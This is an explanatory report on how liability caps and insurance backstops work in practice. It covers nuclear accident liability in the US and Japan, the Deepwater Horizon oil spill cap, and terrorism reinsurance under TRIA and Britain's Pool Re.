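The US industry pool has never had to pay. The most expensive accident was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, which cost the liability insurers about $71 million. Arceneaux and colleagues divide this into $42 million for claimants and $29 million for legal and other expenses. Private cover was at least $140 million at the time, so the insurers paid at most about half of their limit.

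After the Three Mile Island accident, insurers paid quickly at first. Adjusters were ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, and they advanced living expenses to evacuees, some of whom later returned unspent money. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and settled a class action for economic losses. Lawsuits over alleged health effects continued until 2003. The NRC had decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so operators did not have to waive their defences.

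From 1957 to 2018, the insurers handled claims from 243 alleged incidents and paid a total of about $522 million. An accident on the scale of Fukushima would have cost many times that, so this record is better evidence that the private layer can handle a modest accident than that the whole structure works.

Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island took about 12 years and cost $973 million, nearly 14 times what the liability insurers paid. Its owner had only $300 million of property insurance and came close to bankruptcy. Other utilities could see that an accident might ruin them even if it hurt no one outside the plant.

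### How operators police each other

The NRC now requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance to stabilise and decontaminate each site. The only company that sells it is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that the utilities set up in 1980. If its funds run short, NEIL can charge members retrospective premiums several times what they normally pay, so each member has a direct interest in the others running their plants safely.

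Members could not easily check on one another directly, so they do it through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded in December 1979. Its inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants, so they know what good practice looks like. They visit each station about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades confidential but tells the chief executives how their plants compare. NEIL requires INPO membership, uses the grades in setting premiums, and has its own engineers inspect plants.

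*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how peer pressure worked at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after discovering that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote the owner's board a damning letter about its management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Peer pressure had failed until the regulator closed the plant. After that, INPO had both detailed knowledge and considerable authority over what happened next.

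Both organisations can miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. INPO, NEIL and the NRC had all inspected the plant while the hole was growing. It is also hard to tell how much INPO contributed to the industry's improvement since 1979, because the NRC tightened its rules over the same period.

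NEIL covers damage to the plant, not harm to the public. Reactors usually harm the public through core damage, so preventing it protects both. But NEIL's interests diverge from the public's on measures that matter only once radiation escapes, such as evacuation plans and the choice of site. The industry pool gives operators some stake in these measures, because a company with twenty reactors could owe $3.3 billion for an accident at a competitor's plant. But since each operator's share depends on how many reactors it has, the one whose reactor fails pays no more into this second layer than any other operator with the same number.

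### What the cap is worth

Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators do not pay to insure against harm above it. Economists' estimates of its value vary widely. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, inferred the likelihood of accidents of different sizes from private insurance premiums, then extrapolated to a worst case far above the limit. They estimated the subsidy at about $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and about $22 million after 1988, in 1985 dollars. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on that paper, kept the general approach but corrected the calculation, which reduced the post-1988 figure to about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office, in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), valued the subsidy at about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

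Part of the difference comes from changes in the law. Before 1982 the operator's cover stopped at $560 million, but by 2008 it exceeded $10 billion, leaving much less harm uninsured. The correction accounts for another large part. No correction can remove the remaining problem, which is that premiums for the first few hundred million dollars of cover contain very little information about losses of $100 billion.

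The subsidy from the Price-Anderson liability cap can be estimated from current figures by assuming that the whole $1.1 million premium is the expected cost of claims up to $500 million, that accident losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 million, and that the worst possible accident costs $200 billion. The subsidy is then the expected loss between the $16.3 billion cap and the worst case.

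| Pareto exponent | Expected loss above the cap, per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | $4,200 |
| 1.0 | $380,000 |
| 0.7 | $3.9 million |

All three rows fit the same premium exactly, but the highest estimate is more than 900 times the lowest. Even the starting point is doubtful, because real premiums also include expenses and an ambiguity loading, and insurers refund part of them if claims stay low.

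These figures measure expected harm, not the cost of private cover. If investors had to keep another $184 billion ready to cover all 95 reactors, and required an 8% annual return, each reactor's share of the cost would be about $155 million a year. That is far above any published estimate, and it probably explains why the industry says it could not build without the cap, even though the expected loss may be small.

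The $155 million is not a good measure of the subsidy, however, because no utility would buy this cover voluntarily. Without the Act, a company facing a $100 billion judgment could not pay most of it, so the cap relieves it of less than the full damage above $16.3 billion. The Act also makes the owners of the other 94 reactors liable for money that ordinary law would never have obtained from them. Victims of an accident too large for one utility to pay for but smaller than the cap are therefore likely to be better off with the Act.

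### Unlimited liability in Japan

Under a 1961 law, Japanese reactor operators have unlimited liability for nuclear damage, and claimants do not have to prove negligence. But operators had to arrange cover of only ¥120 billion per site, about $800 million at ¥150 to the dollar. Private insurers excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so the state sold an indemnity contract for those.

The tsunami of March 2011 caused meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Japanese law exempts an operator from liability after an exceptionally grave natural disaster, but the government did not apply the exemption. Courts continue to hold TEPCO liable regardless of negligence. Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reports a September judgment for 103 evacuees that found TEPCO liable on this basis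 and the state not liable.

By 31 July 2026 TEPCO had paid about ¥11.74 trillion ($78 billion at the same exchange rate) in compensation, including decontamination, according to its Fukushima office's progress report, *福島復興本社における賠償・環境再生・復興推進等に関する取り組み状況* (2026). In October 2011, after the accident, TEPCO estimated that the final bill would be ¥1.01 trillion. By March 2026 its estimate had risen more than 13-fold, to ¥13.76 trillion. These figures exclude the cost of dismantling the reactors.

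The state's indemnity contract supplied ¥188.9 billion, less than 2% of the payments. Nearly all the rest came from a public body that the government created in 2011 to keep TEPCO solvent. TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026) records that the 172nd request for funds, in August 2026, brought the grants to about ¥11.56 trillion. The government, which has authorised up to ¥15.4 trillion, borrows the money from banks in one-year loans and passes it to TEPCO through the public body, which is supposed to recover it later.

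Much of the recovery comes from the rest of the industry. Japan's nuclear operators pay a total of ¥194.6 billion a year, including ¥67.5 billion from TEPCO, which also pays a further amount that depends on its profits. In effect, Japan imposed retrospective premiums after the accident, whereas US law commits operators to them in advance. The government also counts on selling its TEPCO shares for ¥4 trillion, but at their average price in the 2025 financial year they would fetch ¥1.05 trillion.

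In November 2026, Japan's Board of Audit examined the state funds used for TEPCO's compensation payments, as described in 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). The state will recover its money in the 2050 financial year if everything goes to plan, but not until 2065 if TEPCO's share price and additional payments stay at their 2025 levels. Neither date accounts for interest, which taxpayers bear. Interest cost only ¥50.8 billion in the first fifteen years because rates were close to zero, but it would cost about ¥102 billion a year at the average rate of March 2026.

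## Deepwater Horizon and the oil spill cap that did not hold

No accident has been large enough to reach the US cap on nuclear liability, but the Deepwater Horizon spill was large enough to reach the cap for offshore oil spills. In April 2010, oil and gas escaped from a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP had leased from Transocean. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed for about 84 days. The law appeared to limit BP's liability for everything except the clean-up to $75 million. BP and the other companies involved eventually paid about $67 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025).

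### The Oil Pollution Act of 1990

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. The Act makes a "responsible party" strictly liable for a spill. For an offshore well, this is the company or companies that hold the lease or permit, so victims do not have to work out which contractor made the mistake.

The responsible party must pay the whole cost of removing the oil, plus damages for harm to natural resources and property, lost profits, lost tax revenue, extra public services and lost subsistence fishing or hunting. A hotel can claim for cancelled bookings even if no oil touched its land. For an offshore facility, the Act capped these damages at a total of $75 million.

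Under the U.S. Code, the cap does not apply if the proximate cause of the spill was gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety, construction or operating rules, even if a contractor committed the breach. A company also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or refuses to cooperate with the clean-up.

Offshore operators must prove that they can pay at least part of any liability, through insurance or their own finances. The required amount ranges from $35 million to $150 million, depending on the worst spill the facility could cause, and the top tier begins at 105,000 barrels. BP's well released about 4.9 million barrels, or 47 times that threshold, but the Act did not allow regulators to demand more than $150 million for any facility.

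For losses above the cap, claimants can turn to the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which Congress financed mainly through a tax on each barrel of oil. In 2010 the fund could spend no more than $1 billion on one spill, including at most $500 million for natural resources.

These limits were low even by the standards of 1990. The *Exxon Valdez* spill had cost about $2 billion to clean up and caused $1 billion of damage to natural resources, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill* (March 2011). Tankers had a separate cap based on their size, which covered both clean-up and damages. For a ship as large as the *Exxon Valdez*, it came to $114 million.

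Congress seems to have designed the system for ordinary large spills, and for two decades the system handled them. A 2007 government audit found 51 vessel spills since 1990 that had cost more than $1 million. Only ten of them had led to claims on the fund for costs above the owner's limit.

### What BP paid

In May 2010 BP told the government that it would pay legitimate claims above the $75 million cap and would not ask the trust fund to reimburse it. On 16 June, after talks with the Obama administration, it agreed to put $20 billion into a claims fund in instalments and suspended its dividend. In October it formally waived the cap in court, while denying gross negligence.

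Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who had run the compensation fund for victims of the September 11 attacks, took over the claims process in August. By 10 February 2011 the new claims facility had received 680,200 claims and paid something on 38% of them, for a total of $3.4 billion. About a third of the successful claimants had taken a quick final payment, which required no further documents and was $5,000 for an individual or $25,000 for a business. BP had paid another $400 million before the facility opened.

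In 2012 BP settled with a large class of businesses and individuals. It first estimated the settlement would cost $7.8 billion, but there was no overall limit and the cost rose well above that. BP then spent years arguing that the payment formula rewarded businesses the spill had not harmed. A consent decree in April 2016 resolved the claims of the federal government and five Gulf states for about $20.8 billion, including payments to local governments. By early 2018 BP estimated its total cost at about $65 billion.

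Comparing that total directly with the $75 million cap would exaggerate the shortfall, because the cap never covered clean-up costs or penalties.

| Payment | Amount | Would the cap have limited it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-up and response, by early 2011 | Over $10 billion | No |
| Civil penalty in the 2016 decree | $5.5 billion | No |
| Natural resource damages in the 2016 decree | $8.1 billion | Yes |
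| Economic losses of states and local governments, 2016 | Up to $5.9 billion | Yes |
| Class settlement of 2012, first estimate | $7.8 billion | Mostly |

The last three rows total $21.8 billion, about 290 times the cap. This excludes the $3.8 billion that claimants had already received by February 2011.

### How little insurance contributed

Insurers supplied almost none of this money because BP insured itself. BP was large enough to absorb most of the losses that insurers were willing to cover, and they probably would not have sold it enough cover for the spill.

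BP tried to claim on Transocean's liability policies, which had a combined limit of $750 million, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Deepwater Horizon Decision Serves as Wake-Up Call for Corporate Counsel*. The policies also covered BP as an "additional insured", but BP and the insurers disagreed about the extent of that coverage. Under the drilling contract, Transocean was responsible for pollution that began at or above the water's surface, such as a fuel leak from the rig, and BP was responsible for pollution from the well below.

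A federal district court in Louisiana sided with the insurers in 2011. An appeals court reversed, reasoning that only the wording of the policies mattered, but then withdrew its opinion and asked the Texas Supreme Court for guidance (Simpson Thacher, *In Deepwater Horizon Case, Texas Supreme Court Rules That BP's Additional Insured*, 2015). In February 2015 the Texas court ruled 8–1 against BP (National Law Review, *Texas Supreme Court Rules Additional-Insured Coverage Is Limited by Underlying Indemnification Agreement*, 2015). The policies covered BP only for the risks that Transocean had accepted in the contract, and those did not include oil from the well.

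The ruling mattered a good deal to Transocean, which had its own liabilities, but even the full $750 million would have covered only about 1% of BP's costs.

Because BP insured itself, it also had no outside insurer with a reason to inspect its well. *Deepwater Drilling Recommendations for a Safer Future*, from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, proposed compulsory third-party insurance, partly to add this kind of monitoring.

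### Did the cap fail?

The cap was plainly wrong as an estimate of the harm a well could do, but it may not have failed as a legal limit, because it probably never applied to BP. In September 2014 Carl Barbier, the federal judge hearing the main civil case, ruled that BP's gross negligence and wilful misconduct had caused the spill. That finding would have removed the cap if BP had not already waived it.

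BP therefore gave up less than it seemed to when it waived the cap in 2010. It already owed the entire clean-up cost, investigators were looking for breaches of federal rules, and its future in the Gulf depended on leases and permits from the government it was negotiating with. The waiver probably helped victims mainly by getting them paid sooner. If BP had insisted on the cap, they might have waited more than four years for Barbier's ruling, and longer if BP appealed.

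The exceptions would not have helped victims of a spill that involved no rule violation or gross negligence. If this spill had been such a case and BP had paid only what the Act required, it would have paid for the clean-up but only $75 million in damages. The trust fund had already committed more than $690 million to the spill by 7 November 2010, and BP's repayments to the government did not restore the $1 billion allowance, so only about $310 million would have remained for claims. Together with BP's $75 million, that would have covered less than 2% of the $21.8 billion, although victims might have recovered more under state law.

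A small operator's spill could have left almost as much unpaid without the cap as with it. A company with $500 million in assets and $150 million of insurance might have drilled the same well without partners. If its spill had cost $10 billion to clean up and caused $21.8 billion in damages, the company's $650 million and $1 billion from the trust fund would have covered about 5% of the bill. Because the clean-up alone would have bankrupted the company, abolishing the cap would have given victims a larger legal claim but no more money.

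The outcome depended heavily on which company had drilled the well. The Oil Spill Commission, which President Obama appointed to investigate the disaster, referred to the enormous sums that BP was "willing and able" to spend. A small company could not have spent as much, even if it had been willing to.

Partners could reduce the shortfall, because leaseholders are jointly liable and a victim can pursue any of them for the whole amount owed. Anadarko Petroleum held 25% of BP's well and MOEX Offshore held 10%. Victims of a small operator's spill would be much more likely to recover their losses if the operator had a large oil company as its partner than if it drilled alone.

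### Why the cap survived

Congress came close to abolishing the cap in 2010. Two early bills would have raised it from $75 million to $10 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2010). In July the House passed a bill to remove it. The Senate had a comparable bill ready but never voted on it.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Oil spill panel calls for sweeping changes* (2011), disputes over small, independent companies had stalled legislation to raise the liability cap. Opponents of a much higher cap argued that these companies could not self-insure as BP had and might find cover unaffordable or unavailable, which would force them to leave the Gulf to a few major oil companies. Supporters replied that a company unable to pay for the harm it might cause should not drill there.

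It was unclear how much insurance the market could provide. Some people doubted that it could support a $10 billion requirement, but in September 2010 the reinsurer Munich Re advertised cover of $10 billion to $20 billion. The advertisement is weak evidence of what insurers would have sold, or at what price, because operators had little reason to buy such cover while their liability for damages was capped at $75 million.

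Support for change also came from the right. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in *Oil Spill Liability* that the existing arrangement "socializes risk", because a low cap left a fund financed by the whole industry to pay for one company's spill. But it did not think raising the cap alone would solve the problem.

The Commission wanted Congress to significantly raise both the cap and the required proof of financial means. National Geographic (2011) reported that the seven commissioners could not agree on new amounts and said they had not had time to consult insurers. Raising both makes sense because a higher cap alone would mainly affect companies rich enough to pay. The hypothetical small operator could still comply with the law and go bankrupt with most of its victims unpaid.

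Congress could also have created an industry pool like the one for nuclear reactors, but it did not. A pool could have raised more money than a small operator has, without requiring every company to buy $10 billion of insurance. But offshore drilling involves a more varied group of companies than nuclear power does, and its sites and technology constantly change. The Commission saw these differences as obstacles to copying the nuclear industry's system of mutual inspection. They would also make it harder to agree on each member's share of a pool.

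Boesch (2013), one of the commissioners, told a House committee in June 2013 that the liability limits still needed attention. Changes since then have been modest.

| | April 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for clean-up | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Cap on other damages | $75 million | $167.8 million |
| Most that regulators can require as proof of means | $150 million | $150 million |
| Trust fund's limit for one spill | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
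| Part available for natural resources | $500 million | $750 million |
| Oil tax for the fund | 8 cents a barrel | None |

The increase in the cap only makes up for inflation. The Act had always required regular adjustments, but the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2014), which regulates offshore leasing, made the first one for offshore facilities 24 years after the Act passed. Its latest adjustment took effect in May 2023 (Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, 2023). The bureau cannot raise the cap by more than inflation without new legislation. Its adjustments have now raised the cap on damages above the most that an operator can be required to prove it could pay.

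The trust fund has grown much faster, from $1.7 billion in 2010 to $9.6 billion in 2024, but the law lets it spend less than a sixth of that balance on any one incident. The oil tax expired on 31 December 2025, as the IRS confirmed, but the fund may not shrink soon because its interest income has recently exceeded its spending. It also receives $76 million a year from the Deepwater Horizon penalties until 2031.

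The argument about small operators is now about the cost of plugging old wells and removing platforms. In March 2026 the Interior Department proposed relaxing financial requirements that had kept smaller companies from drilling, according to Foley & Lardner's *Dept of Interior Proposes Revisions to Rules Licensing Producers of Governing Offshore* (2026). Opportune (2026), a consultancy, found that 12 independent offshore companies had gone bankrupt since its 2016 study with $8.4 billion of this work unfinished, but that only about $109 million of it had been left without a company to pay for it.

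Partners, buyers and previous owners took over most of the costs of plugging old wells, which is reassuring. It is much less reassuring about spills, because under the Oil Pollution Act a company that has sold its lease is generally not responsible for a later spill by the new owner.

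## Terrorism reinsurance in the United States and Britain

Britain in 1993 and the United States in 2002 made the state a reinsurer of terrorism losses when private insurers stopped covering them. Terrorism insurance mostly covers a business's own losses, so capping what a company owes to people it harms, as the nuclear and oil laws do, would do little for the owner of a bombed building.

Pool Re, the British reinsurer, charges premiums in advance and has saved £7.4 billion. The American programme has saved nothing and would recover money from policyholders only after an attack.

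### Before and after September 11

Before September 2001, standard US commercial policies covered terrorism, either because the wording mentioned it or because nothing excluded it, according to *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (Hemenway, 2026). Much of this coverage was of the second kind, known as silent coverage, and insurers did not charge separately for it. They had been warned of the risk in February 1993, when a truck bomb under the World Trade Center killed six people and cost insurers several hundred million dollars.

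The attacks of September 11 cost insurers about $32 billion at 2001 prices. The Twin Towers accounted for about $3.6 billion and lost business income for about $11 billion. The rest included aviation, liability, workers' compensation, life insurance and event cancellation claims, as well as damage to other buildings, so the attacks produced claims in lines of business that underwriters normally treated as unrelated. Reinsurers bore roughly two-thirds of the total.

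The industry could pay these claims, but it had too little data on past attacks to price cover for future ones. A longer record might not have helped much, because terrorists choose their targets and change their methods when defences improve. Governments also keep much of the relevant intelligence secret.

Reinsurers withdrew first, because many of their contracts expired at the end of 2001 and they could exclude terrorism from the new ones without a regulator's approval. Insurers needed permission from each state to change their policies, and 45 states had granted it by late February 2002. Under the standard exclusion, policies still covered a conventional attack that cost the industry no more than $25 million and killed or seriously injured fewer than 50 people. State laws also required workers' compensation policies to cover terrorism. Insurers were therefore refusing mainly the catastrophic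 part of the risk.

Lenders usually require a borrower to insure the building that secures the loan, so the terrorism exclusions threatened new construction. Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026) says the exclusions put projects on hold. In 2002 the Real Estate Roundtable, a lobby group for property owners, counted $15.5 billion of projects in 17 states that owners had delayed or cancelled for lack of terrorism cover.

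That survey came from a group that wanted federal help, and a recession was already emptying offices at the time. In 2005 the Congressional Budget Office found that the federal programme had little measurable effect on office construction, construction jobs or bank lending to builders, although it acknowledged that other economic changes might have hidden an effect.

Share prices also provide little evidence that builders and lenders badly needed the programme. The economists Jeffrey Brown, David Cummins and two colleagues studied how investors reacted to 13 events leading to its enactment. Shares in construction, banking and property companies mostly fell. One explanation they offered was that investors had already expected the federal government to rescue businesses after another attack, and that a formal programme made a more generous rescue less likely. If so, the law partly replaced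 an implicit backstop that businesses valued.

### One insurer's losses under TRIA

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, known as TRIA, in November 2002. It was supposed to last three years, but Congress has renewed it four times, most recently in 2019.

Suppose an insurer collected $2 billion in premiums last year in the commercial lines that TRIA covers. It must offer its customers terrorism cover on essentially the same terms as their other cover. For example, if a policy covers accidental fires, the insurer must also offer to cover fires that terrorists start, according to the American Public Power Association, a trade group for publicly owned utilities. Customers can decline. A bomb then destroys several insured buildings, and the insurer owes $1 billion.

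An insurer gets federal money for an attack only if the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, certifies it as an act of terrorism. The attack must have been violent or dangerous, caused damage in the United States (with a few exceptions, such as US aircraft abroad), and been an attempt to coerce the population or influence the government. It must also have caused more than $5 million of property and casualty losses.

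The Treasury pays nothing unless insurers' combined losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in the calendar year. This much higher threshold is TRIA's programme trigger, and this insurer's claims alone exceed it.

Under the US programme, an insurer bears a deductible, or retention, equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums. For an insurer with $2 billion in premiums and a $1 billion loss, the deductible is $400 million. The US Treasury pays 80% of the remaining $600 million, or $480 million, and the insurer pays the other $120 million, which brings the insurer's total to $520 million.

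Because the deductible depends on premiums, an insurer with $10 billion of premiums would have a $2 billion deductible and receive no federal money for the same $1 billion loss. The programme trigger is a greater risk for small insurers. Suppose an insurer with $50 million of premiums suffers a $150 million loss. It would receive $112 million if the whole industry's certified losses that year were $201 million, but if they were $199 million it would receive nothing and might fail.

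Once insured losses in a year reach $100 billion, neither the Treasury nor any insurer that has met its deductible owes more. Policyholders would then receive only part of their insured losses, unless Congress voted more money. Their position would resemble that of nuclear accident victims above the Price-Anderson cap, except that the policyholders would have paid premiums for the missing cover.

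### Who finally pays

The Treasury charges insurers nothing in advance for this reinsurance. After an attack, however, it may have to recover its payments through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies across the country, including those of businesses that declined terrorism cover.

The amount the Treasury must recover depends on a benchmark, roughly the sum of all insurers' deductibles. If insurers have borne less than the benchmark, the Treasury must recover enough of its payments to cover the difference between what they have borne and either the benchmark or the total loss, whichever is smaller. It must collect 140% of that difference. The table shows four possible attacks, assuming a $50 billion benchmark.

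| Insured losses | Deductibles used | Insurers bear | Treasury pays | Compulsory surcharges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.52 billion | $0.48 billion | $0.67 billion |
| $20 billion | $8 billion | $10.4 billion | $9.6 billion | $13.4 billion |
| $80 billion | $35 billion | $44 billion | $36 billion | $8.4 billion |
| $100 billion | $50 billion | $60 billion | $40 billion | None |

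For the first two attacks, the federal payment is more like an expensive loan to the industry's customers than a subsidy. Taxpayers bear a real cost only when losses are very large. The Treasury may then choose to recover the rest of its money, but the law limits the extra surcharge to 3% of premiums a year.

This explains why the Congressional Budget Office found that extending TRIA for seven years would increase both spending and revenue by several billion dollars and reduce the deficit by more than $1 billion, according to the Congressional Record for June 29, 2026. The office has to average over possible attacks, and in most of them the Treasury would presumably collect more than it had paid.

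If an attack occurred in 2029, the renewal bills would require the Treasury to finish collecting the compulsory part of the surcharges by 2031, when many of the businesses paying it might still be recovering.

### Deciding what counts as terrorism

No Treasury Secretary has certified an attack under TRIA. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 killed three people and injured more than 260, and President Obama called it an act of terrorism, but the Treasury did not certify it. Insured losses appear to have been below the $5 million minimum for certification. Most of the harm was to people in the street, whose injuries TRIA does not insure directly.

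Certification would probably have hurt some local businesses. Terrorism exclusions in US policies usually apply only to certified attacks, so without certification, a shop that had declined terrorism cover could still claim for broken windows under its ordinary policy. Certification would have removed that cover, and its insurer would have received no federal money because losses were far below the $200 million trigger.

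The law sets no deadline for the Treasury's decision, which could leave insurers and their customers unsure for months who owes what. The renewal bill that the House passed in June 2026, H.R. 7128, would require the Treasury to announce a review within 30 days of starting it and to decide within 90 days of the announcement. If the Treasury lacked information, it could take up to a year from the date of the damage. An attack would no longer qualify if the Treasury missed its deadline. But these deadlines would apply only once the Treasury began a review, and the bill sets no deadline for beginning one.

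Cyberattacks are even harder to fit into the definition. The Treasury confirmed in 2016 that TRIA can apply to some cyber policies, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in 2025 that many attacks might not qualify. Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* summarises its reasons: an attack on computers may not be violent or dangerous, its purpose may be unclear, and the damage may not occur where the rules require.

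If criminals working abroad disabled the payroll systems of 10,000 US companies and demanded a ransom, the attack would probably not count as terrorism, even if the losses were enormous, because the criminals would be seeking money and not trying to change government policy. The Government Accountability Office suggested that any federal backstop for cyberterrorism might have to be a separate programme, with clearer triggers and requirements for better security.

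### The lapse at the end of 2014

TRIA expired on December 31, 2014 after the Senate failed to vote on a renewal, and President Obama signed one on January 12, 2015. Insurers had already filed conditional exclusions with state regulators, to apply if the federal programme ended. According to Senator Mike Crapo's *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, the exclusions took effect automatically and made terrorism cover effectively unavailable nationwide.

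Crapo was supporting another renewal, and his description may exaggerate how many policyholders lost their cover. The lapse was too short to show much about lending or construction, since a bank could wait 12 days before deciding whether to call in a loan. But the conditional exclusions show that insurers would not promise this cover without federal support, even 13 years after September 11. In that time they had built computer models of possible attacks, bought reinsurance and limited how many policies they sold in any one district.

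### How many businesses buy the cover

The broker Marsh McLennan found that 27% of its large US clients bought terrorism cover for their property in 2003. That share rose to about 60% within a few years and has stayed near that level. The cover has typically cost a few per cent of the property premium, so price alone does not easily explain why the other 40% go without it. Some probably think nobody would attack them, while others may expect the government to help them even if they are uninsured.

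Businesses without terrorism insurance may have to rely on disaster relief after an attack. In 2014 the research institute RAND estimated that the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act would save the federal government money after an attack similar in size to any past attack. More businesses would have insurance, so fewer would need relief, and surcharges would repay the Treasury. The estimate depends on how generous Congress would be to uninsured businesses, which nobody can know in advance.

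### Subsidy and precaution

The budget estimate excludes what private investors would charge for the same promise. In the $100 billion attack above, the Treasury would pay $40 billion. Investors who wanted 8% a year for keeping that sum ready would charge $3.2 billion annually, plus an allowance for expected losses. TRIA gives insurers this standby capital without a fee but requires them to offer terrorism cover in return. Competition probably passes much of the benefit to their customers.

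Some members of Congress have tried to shift more of the cost to the industry. An amendment in the House Financial Services Committee in 2026 would have raised the programme trigger to $250 million, reduced the federal share from 80% to 70%, and ordered a study of an annual fee for insurers. The committee rejected it by 49 votes to 2, according to Hermann.

Cheap cover may give building owners less reason to pay for guards, barriers or a safer location. There is little evidence of how strong this effect has been. No terrorist attack in the United States since 2001 has caused insured losses large enough to test it, and federal security spending has risen over the same period.

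Moral hazard may do less harm in terrorism insurance than in most other kinds. In 2005 the economists Darius Lakdawalla and George Zanjani pointed out that an owner who fortifies one building may divert attackers to the building next door. The owner gains more from the barriers than society does, so a subsidy that makes the owner slightly less cautious is not necessarily wasteful. The argument does not apply to accidents at reactors or oil wells, because making one site safer does not shift the risk to another. It is also weaker for precautions that reduce an attack's damage without diverting it, such as sprinklers and evacuation plans.

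### The renewal bills of 2026

TRIA expires again on December 31, 2027, and lenders want it renewed early because many loans and construction projects run past that date. The Mortgage Bankers Association, whose letter of support is in the Congressional Record, puts total commercial mortgage debt at $5.02 trillion.

The House passed H.R. 7128 by 373 votes to 15 on June 29, 2026. Besides the certification deadlines, the bill would extend the programme to the end of 2034 and, from 2029, double the minimum loss for certification to $10 million. On September 28 the Senate passed its own bill, S. 4395, by unanimous consent, as Hemenway (2026) reported in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*.

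Congress still had to agree on one version. The U.S. Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in April, contained only the seven-year extension and new dates for collecting surcharges. House leaders scheduled a vote on the Senate bill, S. 4395, for December 8, 2026, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings* (2026). If the House passes the bill and the Senate has not changed it substantially since April, the extension could become law without the new deadlines for certification.

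Private investors have started to take a very small part of this risk. In 2026 the insurer AXA XL obtained $67.5 million of protection from the first catastrophe bond to cover US terrorism (Evans 2026, *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond*). That is less than a thousandth of TRIA's annual cap. Insurers' deductibles, which total tens of billions of dollars, are a much better measure of how much terrorism risk the private market now carries.

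### How Pool Re began

Britain's insurers withdrew from terrorism cover nearly a decade before those in the United States. In April 1992 the IRA exploded a bomb outside the Baltic Exchange in the City of London, killing three people and causing hundreds of millions of pounds of damage. Reinsurers decided to exclude terrorism from contracts renewed at the end of the year, and insurers announced that they would stop covering it too. Another large bomb exploded in nearby Bishopsgate in April 1993.

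The government and the industry set up Pool Re that year as a mutual of insurers, and Parliament authorised the Treasury to support it. A member insurer sells terrorism cover to a business and pays Pool Re a premium for reinsurance. The member can claim on Pool Re if the Treasury certifies an attack and the member's losses exceed its retention.

Pool Re at first mainly covered fires and explosions, the kinds of damage the IRA had caused. After September 11, it extended its cover to other kinds of damage, including damage from chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. TRIA gives less protection against these attacks. It requires insurers only to cover terrorism on the same terms as other losses, so a policy that excludes nuclear contamination from an accident can also exclude it from a terrorist attack.

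In 2018 Pool Re extended its cover to physical damage that terrorists cause by interfering with computers remotely. For example, it could cover a fire that terrorists started by remotely disabling a factory's cooling system, but it would not cover the value of data they erased. Requiring physical damage avoids one of the problems with cyberattacks under TRIA, but it excludes the losses most businesses would expect from a cyberattack.

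The 2017 terrorist attack at London Bridge and Borough Market exposed another gap. Police closed the area for days, and traders lost income even though their premises suffered little or no damage. Parliament changed the law in 2019 to let Pool Re reinsure such losses.

### Pool Re's layers

In its annual report for the year to March 31, 2026, Pool Re (2026) describes a coverage tower with £13.1 billion below the Treasury's guarantee. The table lists the layers in the order they would pay.

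| Layer | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Member insurers' retentions | £0.45 billion | £0.45 billion |
| First part of Pool Re's fund | £0.45 billion | £0.90 billion |
| Catastrophe bond and private reinsurance | £2.85 billion | £3.75 billion |
| Rest of Pool Re's fund | £6.99 billion | £10.74 billion |
| Past premiums credited by the Treasury | £2.37 billion | £13.11 billion |
| Treasury loan | Unlimited | |

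If attacks cost insurers £5 billion in a year and used up every member's retention, the members would pay £0.45 billion. Private reinsurers and bond investors would pay £2.85 billion, and Pool Re's own fund would pay the remaining £1.7 billion. An attack on a few streets would probably hit some members much harder than others, so members would pay less than £0.45 billion in retentions and the fund would start paying sooner.

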